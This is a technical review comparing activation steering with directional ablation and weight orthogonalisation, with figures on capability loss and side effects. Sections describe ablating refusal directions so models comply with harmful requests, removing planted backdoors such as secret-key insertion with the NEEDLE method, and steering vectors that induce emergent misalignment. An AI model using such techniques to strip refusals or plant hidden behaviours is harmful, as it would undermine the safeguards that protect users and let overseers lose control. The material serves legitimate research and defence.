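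Removing a random direction is a weak control for weight orthogonalisation. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a typical activation's component along a random direction is about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it changes very little. The behaviour's direction may overlap far more with ordinary activations. A fairer control would remove a direction that overlaps with the average ordinary activation as much as the behaviour's direction does, but is otherwise random.

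Prompting is the easiest practical alternative to test against. Yang and colleagues found that any steering method with a stronger effect than their prompting baseline also had more side effects overall. A prompt has no strength setting, so evaluators have to adjust the steering strength to match the prompt's effect. A small fine-tune, such as a LoRA adapter trained on the same contrast set, is another useful baseline. Saving copies during training lets evaluators pick one with a matching effect. The fine-tune also needs careful tuning, which the one in the Llama 2 comparison didn't get.

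### Would the usual tests catch damage to long tasks?

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage even to fairly short written reasoning. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within three points. At those strengths, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10 points on average. The average is more informative than any single result, because GSM8K was run with only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 steering conditions showed a clear loss individually. In a separate test of free-form answers, some steered Llama 3.1 answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that multiple-choice tests cannot detect.

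Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, steered models to shorten their reasoning on 500 competition mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, contrastive activation addition made the reasoning 19% shorter, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. Asking for shorter reasoning in the prompt made it 30% shorter and left accuracy at 47.2%. Some loss might be expected from thinking less, and *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models generally score lower when steered to reason less. But the prompt shortened the reasoning more and reduced accuracy much less, so most of the loss came from the steering itself. The loss was visible on a standard test of written mathematics, but might well not have shown up on a single-pass MMLU test, which Cai and colleagues did not run.

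Hard problems give an unreliable measure if there are too few of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a small experiment that steered single features in a Gemma model. Steering one feature lowered the score on the AIME mathematics competition from 26.7% to 20.0%, and the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the drop there is two problems and could easily be chance. Testing a model on long inputs also doesn't show whether it can still write long outputs. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports changes of at most 6.1 points on 180 multiple-choice questions with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, but the models didn't have to write anything.

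There is much less evidence about agents, models that use tools over many steps. According to *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), earlier work on steering tool use tested either an on-off switch or a single choice between two tools. Cai and colleagues also checked what happened after the first decision. In Qwen3-8B, a PCA steering vector gave slightly more correct first decisions than prompting (42.0% against 40.5%), but the model then completed the follow-up step less often (16.3% against 24.5%). Testing only the first decision would have wrongly ranked steering above prompting.

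A further test used 600 multi-turn conversations in which each tool call affected the later ones. The unmodified models succeeded in only 0.5% to 8.3% of them, so there was little room for steering to lower the success rate. Measuring how much steering reduces capability on long agent tasks would require a model that completes perhaps half of them without steering, and detecting a loss of one percentage point would require several thousand tasks.

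## Which method preserves capability better

In the most direct comparison available, removing a direction reduced capability far less than subtracting a vector did. Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 chat models from 2023 and 2024, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found one mean-difference vector, then either removed its direction throughout the model or subtracted the vector at a single layer, at full strength and at every token. Both operations largely stopped the models from refusing certain requests.

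### Loss in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on three kinds of text. The first two were web text from a collection called the Pile, and a public set of instructions with answers called Alpaca. For the third, they had each unmodified model answer 100 Alpaca instructions, then measured the changed model's loss on those answers.

| Text | Average rise in loss after removal | Average rise after subtraction | Models in which removal did better |
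|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.004 | 0.160 | 13 of 13 |
| Alpaca answers | 0.010 | 0.093 | 9 of 13 |
| The model's own answers | 0.023 | 0.313 | 13 of 13 |

On the models' own answers, the largest rise in loss after removal (0.068, in Yi 34B) was smaller than the smallest rise after subtraction (0.102, in Llama 2 70B). The two sets of results don't overlap on web text either, where removal slightly lowered the loss in six models. Changes that small, in either direction, are probably noise.

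For one model, Llama 3 8B, the researchers also ran a small fine-tune with the same aim:

| Llama 3 8B | Web text | Alpaca answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Direction removed | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Vector subtracted | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

Removal and subtraction changed the target behaviour in this model by the same amount, so their effects on capability can be compared directly. The unmodified model's loss of 0.195 means it gave a typical token of its own answers a probability of about 82%. Removal lowered that to 81%, fine-tuning to 76% and subtraction to 64%.

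These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because even a harmless preference for different wording raises the loss on the model's own answers. But this affects all three methods, and the ranking is the same on web text, which avoids the problem. The fine-tune's place in the ranking is less certain, because it changed the target behaviour slightly more than the other two methods did. Its training answers also came from a different model, so part of its higher loss may come from imitating that model's style.

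Style may also explain why subtraction did better than removal on Alpaca in four models. All four are Llama models, and the gap was at most 0.050. In three of them, subtraction brought the loss below that of the unmodified model, though subtracting this vector is unlikely to have made the models more capable. Other writers produced the Alpaca answers, so a model can lower its loss by moving closer to their style. The fine-tune seems to have done this. Its Alpaca loss fell by 0.286, and Arditi and colleagues suspect that its training answers resembled Alpaca's.

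Subtraction did less damage in larger models. In the Llama 2 family, it raised the loss on the model's own answers by 0.342 at 7 billion parameters, 0.234 at 13 billion and 0.102 at 70 billion. It also did less damage to the largest model than to the smallest in the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen families, but not in Yi. This fits what Braun and colleagues saw when they steered summaries, and it suggests the gap between the two methods could be narrower in today's much larger models. Removal still did less damage than subtraction in Llama 2 70B, where it raised the loss by only 0.003.

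Arditi and colleagues attribute the difference to overshooting, which they illustrate with activations from Gemma 7B on 128 prompts that normally trigger the behaviour and 128 that don't. Subtraction brought the first group close to the second, but it also moved the second group into a region the model's activations rarely occupy. Removal left the second group much closer to its starting point. The explanation fits the test, because all three texts are ordinary and contain little of the behaviour to remove. It would be more convincing if they had shown that the models with the most overshooting also had the largest rises in loss, but they plotted only one model.

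### How far the result reaches

The comparison tested subtraction at only one strength, which may have been too high. Both operations brought the target behaviour close to zero, but a weaker subtraction might have done the same. If half the vector would have been enough, subtracting all of it damaged capability more than necessary.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole gap. For small changes, the rise in loss tends to grow with the square of the strength. If so, halving the strength in Llama 3 8B would cut the rise from 0.246 to about 0.06, which is more than three times the rise after removal. Subtraction would match removal only at about 27% of the strength used. That would move the average activation with the behaviour only about a quarter of the way to the ordinary average, which seems unlikely to eliminate the behaviour. If loss grows more slowly than the square,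 subtraction would have to be even weaker to match removal.

Removal also acted at more layers, but this probably doesn't explain why it did better, since acting at more layers seems more likely to add damage than to prevent it. The comparison doesn't show how removal would perform at a single layer.

Ablation can harm capability in some settings. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes an experiment that aimed to remove one class of concept from a model and keep the others. Ablating a direction at layer 14 alone eliminated the other classes too and made perplexity very high. Activation steering changed the intended concept precisely, though it also raised perplexity substantially. The ablated direction may have overlapped with something all the classes had in common, in which case setting the component to zero would damage every class at once.

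The 2024 comparison also covers only the reduction of a single behaviour. Other behaviours may have directions that overlap more with ordinary activations, and removing those directions would reduce capability more.

Removing a component from the activations preserves capability better than adding a constant to them. This advantage doesn't come from editing weights instead of activations, because either operation could be stored in the weights with the same loss of capability.

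Arditi and colleagues reported benchmark scores for the orthogonalised models but not for the ones with the vector subtracted. Their loss figures do not measure how many more mathematics problems or knowledge questions a model would get wrong after subtraction, so a comparison on benchmarks has to rely on separate experiments on each method.

### Benchmark scores after orthogonalisation

The orthogonalised models did well on most tests. The table below shows the average change across the 13 models, in percentage points, and the model with the largest drop.

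| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) |
| ARC | Science questions | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 (Yi 34B) |
| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 (Llama 3 8B) |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, with written working | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) |
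| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) |

The average loss was below one point on every test except TruthfulQA. Most individual changes were too small to distinguish from noise, especially on TinyHellaSwag, which has only 400 questions.

Qwen 7B is the main exception. Its GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%, a net loss of about one in eight of the problems it had been able to solve. It also lost 2 points on MMLU, and both drops were statistically significant. Without Qwen 7B, the average GSM8K loss falls from 0.8 to 0.3 points. However, a developer usually edits one model, and a low average across 13 models does not rule out a large loss in that one. Qwen 7B's result was not predictable from its family or size, since Qwen 14B lost only 1 point on GSM8K and Qwen 72B gained 0.8.

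The loss measurements partly predicted the drops in capability. Yi 34B, which fell by 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, had the largest rise in loss on its own answers after removal, and Qwen 7B had the third largest. Gemma 2B had the second largest but did not lose much on the benchmarks. However, it had solved only 11% of the GSM8K problems before removal, so its score there could not fall far. A check on 100 of the model's own answers takes little enough compute to run before the longer tests.

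These scores are limited evidence about chat assistants because Arditi and colleagues, following the practice of a public leaderboard, presented the questions without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. Of the six tests, only GSM8K requires the model to write out several steps correctly, and its solutions are short.

### Why TruthfulQA scores fell in every model

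All 13 orthogonalised models lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. This cannot be a general loss of knowledge, because MMLU scores barely changed. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test overlaps with the behaviour they removed. TruthfulQA includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, where a cautious model corrects the question's premise or declines to answer.

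In one example, the models were asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, explaining that there is no conclusive evidence for it. The orthogonalised version called it "the eternal question" and speculated about why governments might hide the truth. Orthogonalisation had apparently made the model less likely to challenge the user, as well as less likely to refuse.

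Two other findings support this account. Earlier researchers had seen TruthfulQA scores fall after fine-tuning the same behaviour away, which suggests that the drop comes from losing the behaviour rather than from the editing method. Panickssery and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they steered against a different behaviour, sycophancy. Subtracting a sycophancy vector from Llama 2 13B raised the average probability of the correct TruthfulQA answer from 0.60 to 0.62, while adding the vector lowered it to 0.57. These changes are small, but they make sense if a less agreeable model is less likely to accept a false premise.

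TruthfulQA is therefore a poor test of general capability for either method. A developer removing sycophancy might see the score rise even if the edit had slightly damaged the model in other ways. The drop in the orthogonalised models still matters, because their users would get worse answers to questions like those in TruthfulQA.

### Benchmark scores under activation addition

For their 570-question MMLU test, Panickssery and colleagues rewrote each question with two possible answers. Without steering, Llama 2 13B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63.

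| Behaviour | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Survival instinct | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 |

They conclude that steering does not significantly affect MMLU performance. This is fair for the middle column, where six of the seven scores are within 2 points of the original. It is too strong for the right-hand column, where subtracting the vector lowered the score by 2 to 6 points for six of the seven behaviours, including 5 points for sycophancy. With 570 questions, a 5-point difference is probably too large to be chance.

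The two-answer format makes these losses look smaller than they are. Random guessing would score 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 13 points above chance. Subtracting the sycophancy vector removed 5 of those points, and subtracting the hallucination vector removed 6. Some of this may be lower confidence rather than lower accuracy, since the score is an average probability, and the right answer's probability can fall while staying above the other answer's.

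Subtraction also changed the target behaviour less, despite reducing capability more. In the same model, steered one layer earlier, adding the hallucination vector raised the behaviour by 24 points, and subtracting it lowered the behaviour by 12. Subtraction reduced the MMLU score by 6 points, while addition did not reduce it. The vectors all had the same length, so the size of the change to the activations does not explain the difference. It seems to depend on the direction of the change, and refusal shows the opposite pattern, with addition reducing the score by 4 points and subtraction not reducing it. A developer should therefore test the operation they plan to use, because addition can be harmless when subtraction is not.

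Refusal is also the only behaviour for which both teams tested Llama 2 13B on MMLU. Neither orthogonalising the model nor subtracting the contrastive vector lowered its score. But in the loss comparison, subtraction more than tripled the model's loss on its own answers, from 0.102 to 0.336. This contrast is consistent with a multiple-choice test missing damage that appears when the model writes, but it is only suggestive because the two teams used different vectors, layers and token positions.

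Carefully tuning the strength can reduce the damage. At the strengths Raj chose to keep drops in multiple-choice scores within 3 points, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6% across seven behaviours and four models, a rise in loss of about 0.06. In the 2024 comparison, loss on web text rose by 0.160 for subtraction and 0.004 for removal. This comparison is rough because the texts, models and behaviours all differ, and Raj did not match the size of the effect. It suggests that tuning can more than halve the damage from a constant vector but still leaves it well above the damage from removal.

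### What later studies add

Later studies mostly support the finding that removing a single direction reduces capability only slightly, but they narrow the conditions under which it holds. No later study that includes both operations has repeated the 2024 comparison at matched effect, so these studies don't fully confirm or overturn its result.

The clearest support comes from Wang and colleagues' study of false refusals, in which a model declines a safe request, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room, because it superficially resembles a harmful one. They adjusted a direction for this behaviour so that ablating it would leave refusals of harmful requests intact, then ablated it in five chat models.

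| Model | Change in MMLU | Change in ARC | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | −0.8 | −0.3 | 38.4 → 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.2 | −1.1 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.4 | −0.1 | 11.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.3 | −0.4 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.4 | −0.2 | 6.9 → 6.9 |

They describe all the changes as smaller than 1.0, which is slightly wrong for Llama 3 8B on ARC. All ten accuracy scores fell. Any one of these drops could be noise, but ten together suggest a small real loss, averaging about 0.4 points on each test. Kim and colleagues also report losses below 1% from the weight edits they used to remove planted backdoors.

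Wang and colleagues also tried a standard system prompt that told the models to be safe. It lowered ARC scores by 5.6 to 8.4 points in four of the five models, many times the drop from ablation. Prompting can therefore also reduce capability substantially, although this prompt made the models more cautious, whereas ablation made them less so.

Their comparison with an activation-steering method called SCAN is less useful. Llama 2 7B scored 47.2% on MMLU after ablation and 40.5% after SCAN, and its perplexity rose by 0.1 and 1.56 respectively. But they copied SCAN's figures from its own paper, which may have used a different test set-up. SCAN also reduced false refusals more, which may explain some of the extra damage. In one test, the model complied with 91.8% of safe requests after SCAN and 85.2% after ablation.

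*SteeringSafety* tested more behaviours, using both ablation and addition on the same three models. It also included the affine version of ablation from Marshall and colleagues, which sets the component to its ordinary average instead of zero. Scores on multiple-choice reasoning questions changed by less than 2% on average, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. That average covers all the methods, so it can't be used to rank them. It also excludes every setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount, because the researchers had discarded those settings.

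For an overall comparison, they divided each method's effect on the target by the typical size of its changes elsewhere. Those other changes include social behaviour and moral judgement as well as reasoning, so the ratio is not a pure measure of capability. A higher ratio is better, and a negative one means that the target behaviour got worse. The ratios for reducing hallucination and bias were:

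| Method | Hallucination: Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Bias: Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Affine ablation | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| Addition of a PCA direction at one layer | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
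| Addition of PCA directions at several layers | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

Directional ablation had a better ratio than contrastive activation addition for bias in all three models. For hallucination, it did worse in two of the three, and no method did well. Adding vectors at several layers had the best ratio for bias in two models. The advantage of removal therefore does not hold for every behaviour or against every form of addition.

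The ratios need some caution because the researchers did not match the size of the effects. A method can have a high ratio while doing very little, if it disturbs other things even less, and none of the bias interventions closed more than 20% of the gap to a perfect score. For the behaviour in the 2024 comparison, contrastive activation addition had ratios between 0 and 0.9, far below those of ablation, but this was mainly because it barely changed the behaviour, so the low ratios are not evidence that addition damages a model.

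For that same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B, plain ablation exceeded the researchers' limit on changes to ordinary text for every direction they tried, so they had no usable setting to report. The affine version stayed within the limit. The reason may be that zero is not a neutral value in that model, which Marshall and colleagues argue is often the case. But the affine version also acted at only one layer, while plain ablation acted at all of them, and either difference could have reduced its effect on ordinary text.

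The largest recent benchmark, by Yang and colleagues, compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. It included addition of the mean-difference vector but not directional ablation, so it can't show which of the two preserves capability better. It did find that methods that learn their intervention through training tended to offer better trade-offs than methods that compute a direction directly from examples. A developer who is able to do some training may gain more from that than from choosing between adding and removing an untrained direction.

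Removing several directions can do further damage. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in two models and used another language model to judge whether the answers were coherent. Ablating three or five directions made answers less coherent in Qwen2.5-3B, but the researchers flagged no such problem in Llama 3.1 8B. Activations in the Qwen model have 2,048 dimensions, so even five directions are a tiny share. The damage must therefore come from what those particular directions represent, and the later ones in a set probably represent more that is unrelated to the target behaviour.

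This matters most for behaviours that one direction does not capture. When the same researchers studied refusals caused by an instruction in the prompt rather than by safety training, even five directions failed to control the behaviour reliably. The low losses reported in 2024 are for a behaviour that a single direction could remove. For a behaviour spread across several directions, a developer may have to choose between leaving part of it in place and removing enough directions to damage the model's writing.

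## Effects on behaviours that were not the target

An intervention can change a model's social behaviour and its moral or political judgements in ways that knowledge and mathematics tests do not detect. In the *SteeringSafety* experiments, reasoning scores hardly moved, but these behaviours and judgements changed by more than 10% on average in Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5% in the Gemma and Qwen models. The social behaviours included sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily, and the largest deterioration in any of them was 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

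### How one direction disturbs another

The simplest explanation is that the directions for different behaviours overlap. In the worked example, the sycophancy direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the steering vector is (3, 4, 0). Suppose the model also represents caution along the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with r̂. Subtracting the steering vector lowers the caution component of every activation by 5 × 0.48 = 2.4. Ablating r̂ lowers it by 4 × 0.48 = 1.92 in the average sycophantic activation and raises it by 0.48 in the average ordinary one.

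Both operations therefore affect the model's caution, but removal affects it less on ordinary text if the activations on that text have only a small component along r̂.

This arithmetic covers only the intervention's immediate effect on the activation. Later layers take the changed activation as input, so their outputs change too, and this can alter behaviours whose directions did not overlap with r̂.

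### Removing a backdoor while protecting refusals

Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with planted backdoors. The directions they wanted to remove overlapped with the ones their models used to refuse harmful requests, so removing a backdoor also made a model more willing to give harmful answers. Their method, NEEDLE, removes the first while protecting the second. It has four steps:

1. Estimate a backdoor direction at each layer, from 100 prompts with and without the trigger.
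2. Estimate a refusal subspace, which is the space spanned by four perpendicular directions. The first is essentially the mean difference between answers that refuse harmful requests and answers that comply. The other three capture the main ways in which individual pairs of answers depart from that average.
3. Edit the layer's output matrices so that they write nothing along the backdoor direction and write exactly what they did before along the four protected ones.
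4. Correct the drift along the protected directions with a second, small change to the layer's MLP output matrix, which must not write along the backdoor direction either. Then move on to the next layer.

For the first step, Kim and colleagues average the activations over every token of the model's answer. When they used only the first token, the plain weight edit left one backdoor in Gemma working 78.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the full average. Another backdoor makes the model refuse harmless requests. The usual contrast would mostly have measured refusal itself, so they placed the same ordinary answer after both versions of the prompt so that only the trigger differed.

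The edit in the third step is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = b − R(Rᵀb)

Here b is the unit backdoor direction, the columns of R are the protected directions, and u is the part of b outside the protected subspace. This version removes the component along b by subtracting along u, rather than along b as ordinary weight orthogonalisation does.

For example, let b be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and let the only protected direction be (0, 1, 0), so that u is (0.6, 0, 0). The column (2, 1, 0) has a component of 2 along b. The protected edit changes the column to (−1.33, 1, 0), which has no component along b and keeps its second entry. The ordinary edit produces (0.8, −0.6, 0), which changes the protected entry from 1 to −0.6.

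Protection makes the edit larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between b and the protected subspace. In this example, the column moves by 3.33 instead of 2. If b lies entirely inside the subspace, u is zero and no such edit exists.

Kim and colleagues measured this overlap for three kinds of backdoor, averaged over the layers they edited:

| Hidden behaviour | Overlap with first refusal direction: Gemma | Qwen | Overlap with all four: Gemma | Qwen |
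|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Inserts a secret key into code | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

In a space of a few thousand dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace, so even the figures for the code backdoor are well above chance. The insult backdoor in Gemma has an overlap of 0.11 with a single refusal direction, and someone who had checked only that direction would probably have concluded that there was little to worry about. At the high end, an overlap of 0.86 makes the protected edit about twice as large as the ordinary one.

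### What the protected edit achieved

The main experiments used two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Kim and colleagues planted each of the three hidden behaviours with two kinds of trigger, a nonsense word and a statement of the current year, for six attacks per model. They compared NEEDLE with four defences based on fine-tuning. SFT trains the model on ordinary examples, and OSFT trains it on the same examples with the trigger inserted. CROW penalises sharp changes in activations from one layer to the next. BD-VAX compares clean and deliberately backdoored copies of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses them and then fine-tunes.

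The table gives averages over the six attacks. Attack success is the share of triggered prompts that produced the hidden behaviour. Capability loss is a percentage of the backdoored model's benchmark score, so a negative figure means an improvement. The change in harmful answers is in percentage points.

| Defence | Attack success: Gemma | Qwen | Capability loss: Gemma | Qwen | Harmful answers: Gemma | Qwen | KL divergence: Gemma | Qwen |
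|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 5.0% | 0.48% | 0.72% | +3.95 | −3.74 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| SFT | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.77% | −2.00% | +1.44 | −2.43 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| OSFT | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.70% | −1.90% | +5.96 | +3.44 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.80% | 4.49% | +19.78 | +3.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.64% | −3.89% | +6.49 | +1.35 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

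NEEDLE removed the backdoors most reliably and changed ordinary answers least. Only CROW on Gemma was nearly as reliable, and it did much more damage. The difference in damage is probably smaller than the difference in KL divergence, however. Three of the four fine-tuning defences improved benchmark scores, perhaps by repairing some of the damage from planting the backdoor. Such a repair raises the KL divergence from the backdoored model without doing any harm.

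OSFT is the fairest comparison with NEEDLE, since both use knowledge of the trigger. Its average is misleading, because it left the code backdoor working at least 84% of the time but cut the other two to 1% or less, which is better than NEEDLE managed in most cases. OSFT may have failed on code because Kim and colleagues trained it on 100 general instructions, while the code backdoor responds only to programming requests. They gave NEEDLE programming prompts, and OSFT might have done much better with the same ones.

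The advantage of the weight edit is clearer in its off-target effects. Removing the backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests increased harmful answers by 12 to 19 points with OSFT and by 2 to 9 points with NEEDLE. That backdoor was also the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with attack success still as high as 15.5% in Qwen afterwards. This is expected when the direction to remove lies mostly inside the subspace to protect.

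Qwen's average rate of harmful answers fell by 3.74 points across the six attacks, but this apparent improvement comes from a single attack, in which the rate fell from 57% to 28%. Over the other five, the rate rose by 1.2 points on average. In one Gemma model, it rose from 6.8% to 15.9% despite the protection.

### Damage that the usual measures missed

Kim and colleagues also took the method apart, using Gemma with the insult backdoor:

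| Version of the edit | Attack success | Capability loss | KL divergence | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.5% | 0.26% | 0.04 | 14.0 points |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 0.67% | 0.04 | 11.6 points |
| Four protected, no drift correction | 2.0% | −0.31% | 0.04 | 6.7 points |
| Full method | 3.0% | 0.21% | 0.05 | 5.8 points |
| Full method, applied to all 34 layers | 0.0% | 4.05% | 0.22 | 2.1 points |

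The unprotected edit and the full method score almost the same on benchmarks and KL divergence, but the unprotected edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 8 points more. The KL test used ordinary prompts, which give a model little reason to refuse. A developer who relied on these two measures would have approved either version. The result on Qwen was similar, where the rate rose 12.8 points without protection and 4.0 with it.

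Most of the benefit came from protecting four directions instead of one. The drift correction may have added nothing, because the 0.9-point difference is within the noise for a test of 749 prompts. This backdoored model already gave harmful answers to 47.5% of the requests before the edit made it somewhat less safe. The effect could be larger or smaller in a well-behaved model.

Editing all the layers removed the backdoor completely and reduced the harm to refusals, but capability loss rose from 0.21% to 4.05%. The backdoor signal was weak in the early layers, so the directions estimated there probably carried mostly unrelated information. Arditi and colleagues also edited every layer and lost much less capability, but they used a single direction for all of them.

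In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, NEEDLE cut attack success from 100% to 0.5% with no change in harmful answers. Kim and colleagues had also trained this model on examples of refusing harmful requests. The smaller models with the insult backdoor had not received this training, so that, rather than model size, may explain the difference in results.

NEEDLE works only if the defender already knows the trigger, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether later training could restore a removed backdoor. They also did not compare NEEDLE with run-time steering. The study therefore shows that protecting a subspace improves a weight edit, but not that a weight edit disturbs other behaviours less than steering does.

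### Side effects of adding a vector

Adding steering vectors also affects refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Harmful answers became more or less common depending on the vector. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In the test with the clearest effects, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models.

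That looks like strong support for the overlap explanation, but subtracting the overlapping part from each vector before adding it reduced the effect on harmful answers by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. For the backdoor edit, protecting a single direction reduced the rise in harmful answers by 17%, while protecting four directions and correcting the drift reduced it by 58%. The experiments are too different to compare exactly, but both suggest that a single direction leaves out much of what needs protecting.

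Overlap predicts side effects much less well across a wider range of behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) defined 67 behaviours, built mean-difference vectors for them in three models, and kept the roughly 50 vectors per model that reliably changed their target behaviour. They steered with each vector and had another language model rate the answers for all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007, so the side effects do not come from simply disturbing the model.

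One pattern, a trade-off between long, explanatory answers and terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. A vector meant to make a model show more initiative may therefore also make it wordier, which changes its ratings for several other behaviours.

Cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement Ong and colleagues tried reached 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, gives each pair of behaviours a single value, so it cannot predict both side effects when they have opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Opposite signs occurred in 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions.

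Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. This conflicts with the safety audit by Li and colleagues, who tested far fewer vectors and used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Each result could hold in its own setting. A low similarity to the refusal direction therefore does not show that a vector is safe.

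A better forecast of side effects has to account for the later layers. Ong and colleagues trained a linear map to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, then passed each steering vector through it and compared the result with classifiers for the other behaviours. For the largest predicted side effects, this method predicted the sign correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It works without any steered text, but it predicts the direction of a side effect better than its size.

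### Behaviours linked by training

Some side effects remain even when a researcher deliberately removes the overlap. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about a fictional character, Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. The training alone did not make the model do either of these things. When the researchers added a vector for the rubber-duck style, the model also began discouraging friendships, in up to 70% of its answers. The same vector had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

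They then subtracted the friendship direction's projection from the style vector and steered again. The model still discouraged friendships in up to 60% of its answers. For their other two characters, the unintended behaviour reached 70% and 80% after the same correction. These are the highest rates from a search over layers and steering strengths, and each appears to rest on only ten answers, so the exact figures mean little. There is stronger evidence that steering caused the behaviour, since it never appeared without steering. The model had apparently learned to associate the two traits, and later layers could produce the second once the first was present.

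Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to limit side effects without listing the behaviours to protect. They look for a new activation x that has a chosen similarity to the target direction and the same length as the original activation h, while keeping the following quantity as small as possible:

damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, so a change counts as more damaging along directions where ordinary activations are large. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, higher damage by this measure was associated with lower accuracy on six benchmarks (correlations stronger than −0.9). But a behaviour that seldom appears in ordinary text, such as refusing a dangerous request, contributes little to Σ and may get little protection. NEEDLE avoids this problem by having the developer specify the subspace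 to protect, though it protects only what the developer includes.

### Misalignment from a narrow vector

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can do the same. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference in activations. They then added this vector to the original model's activations and gave the model harmful requests unrelated to programming. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent.

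| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
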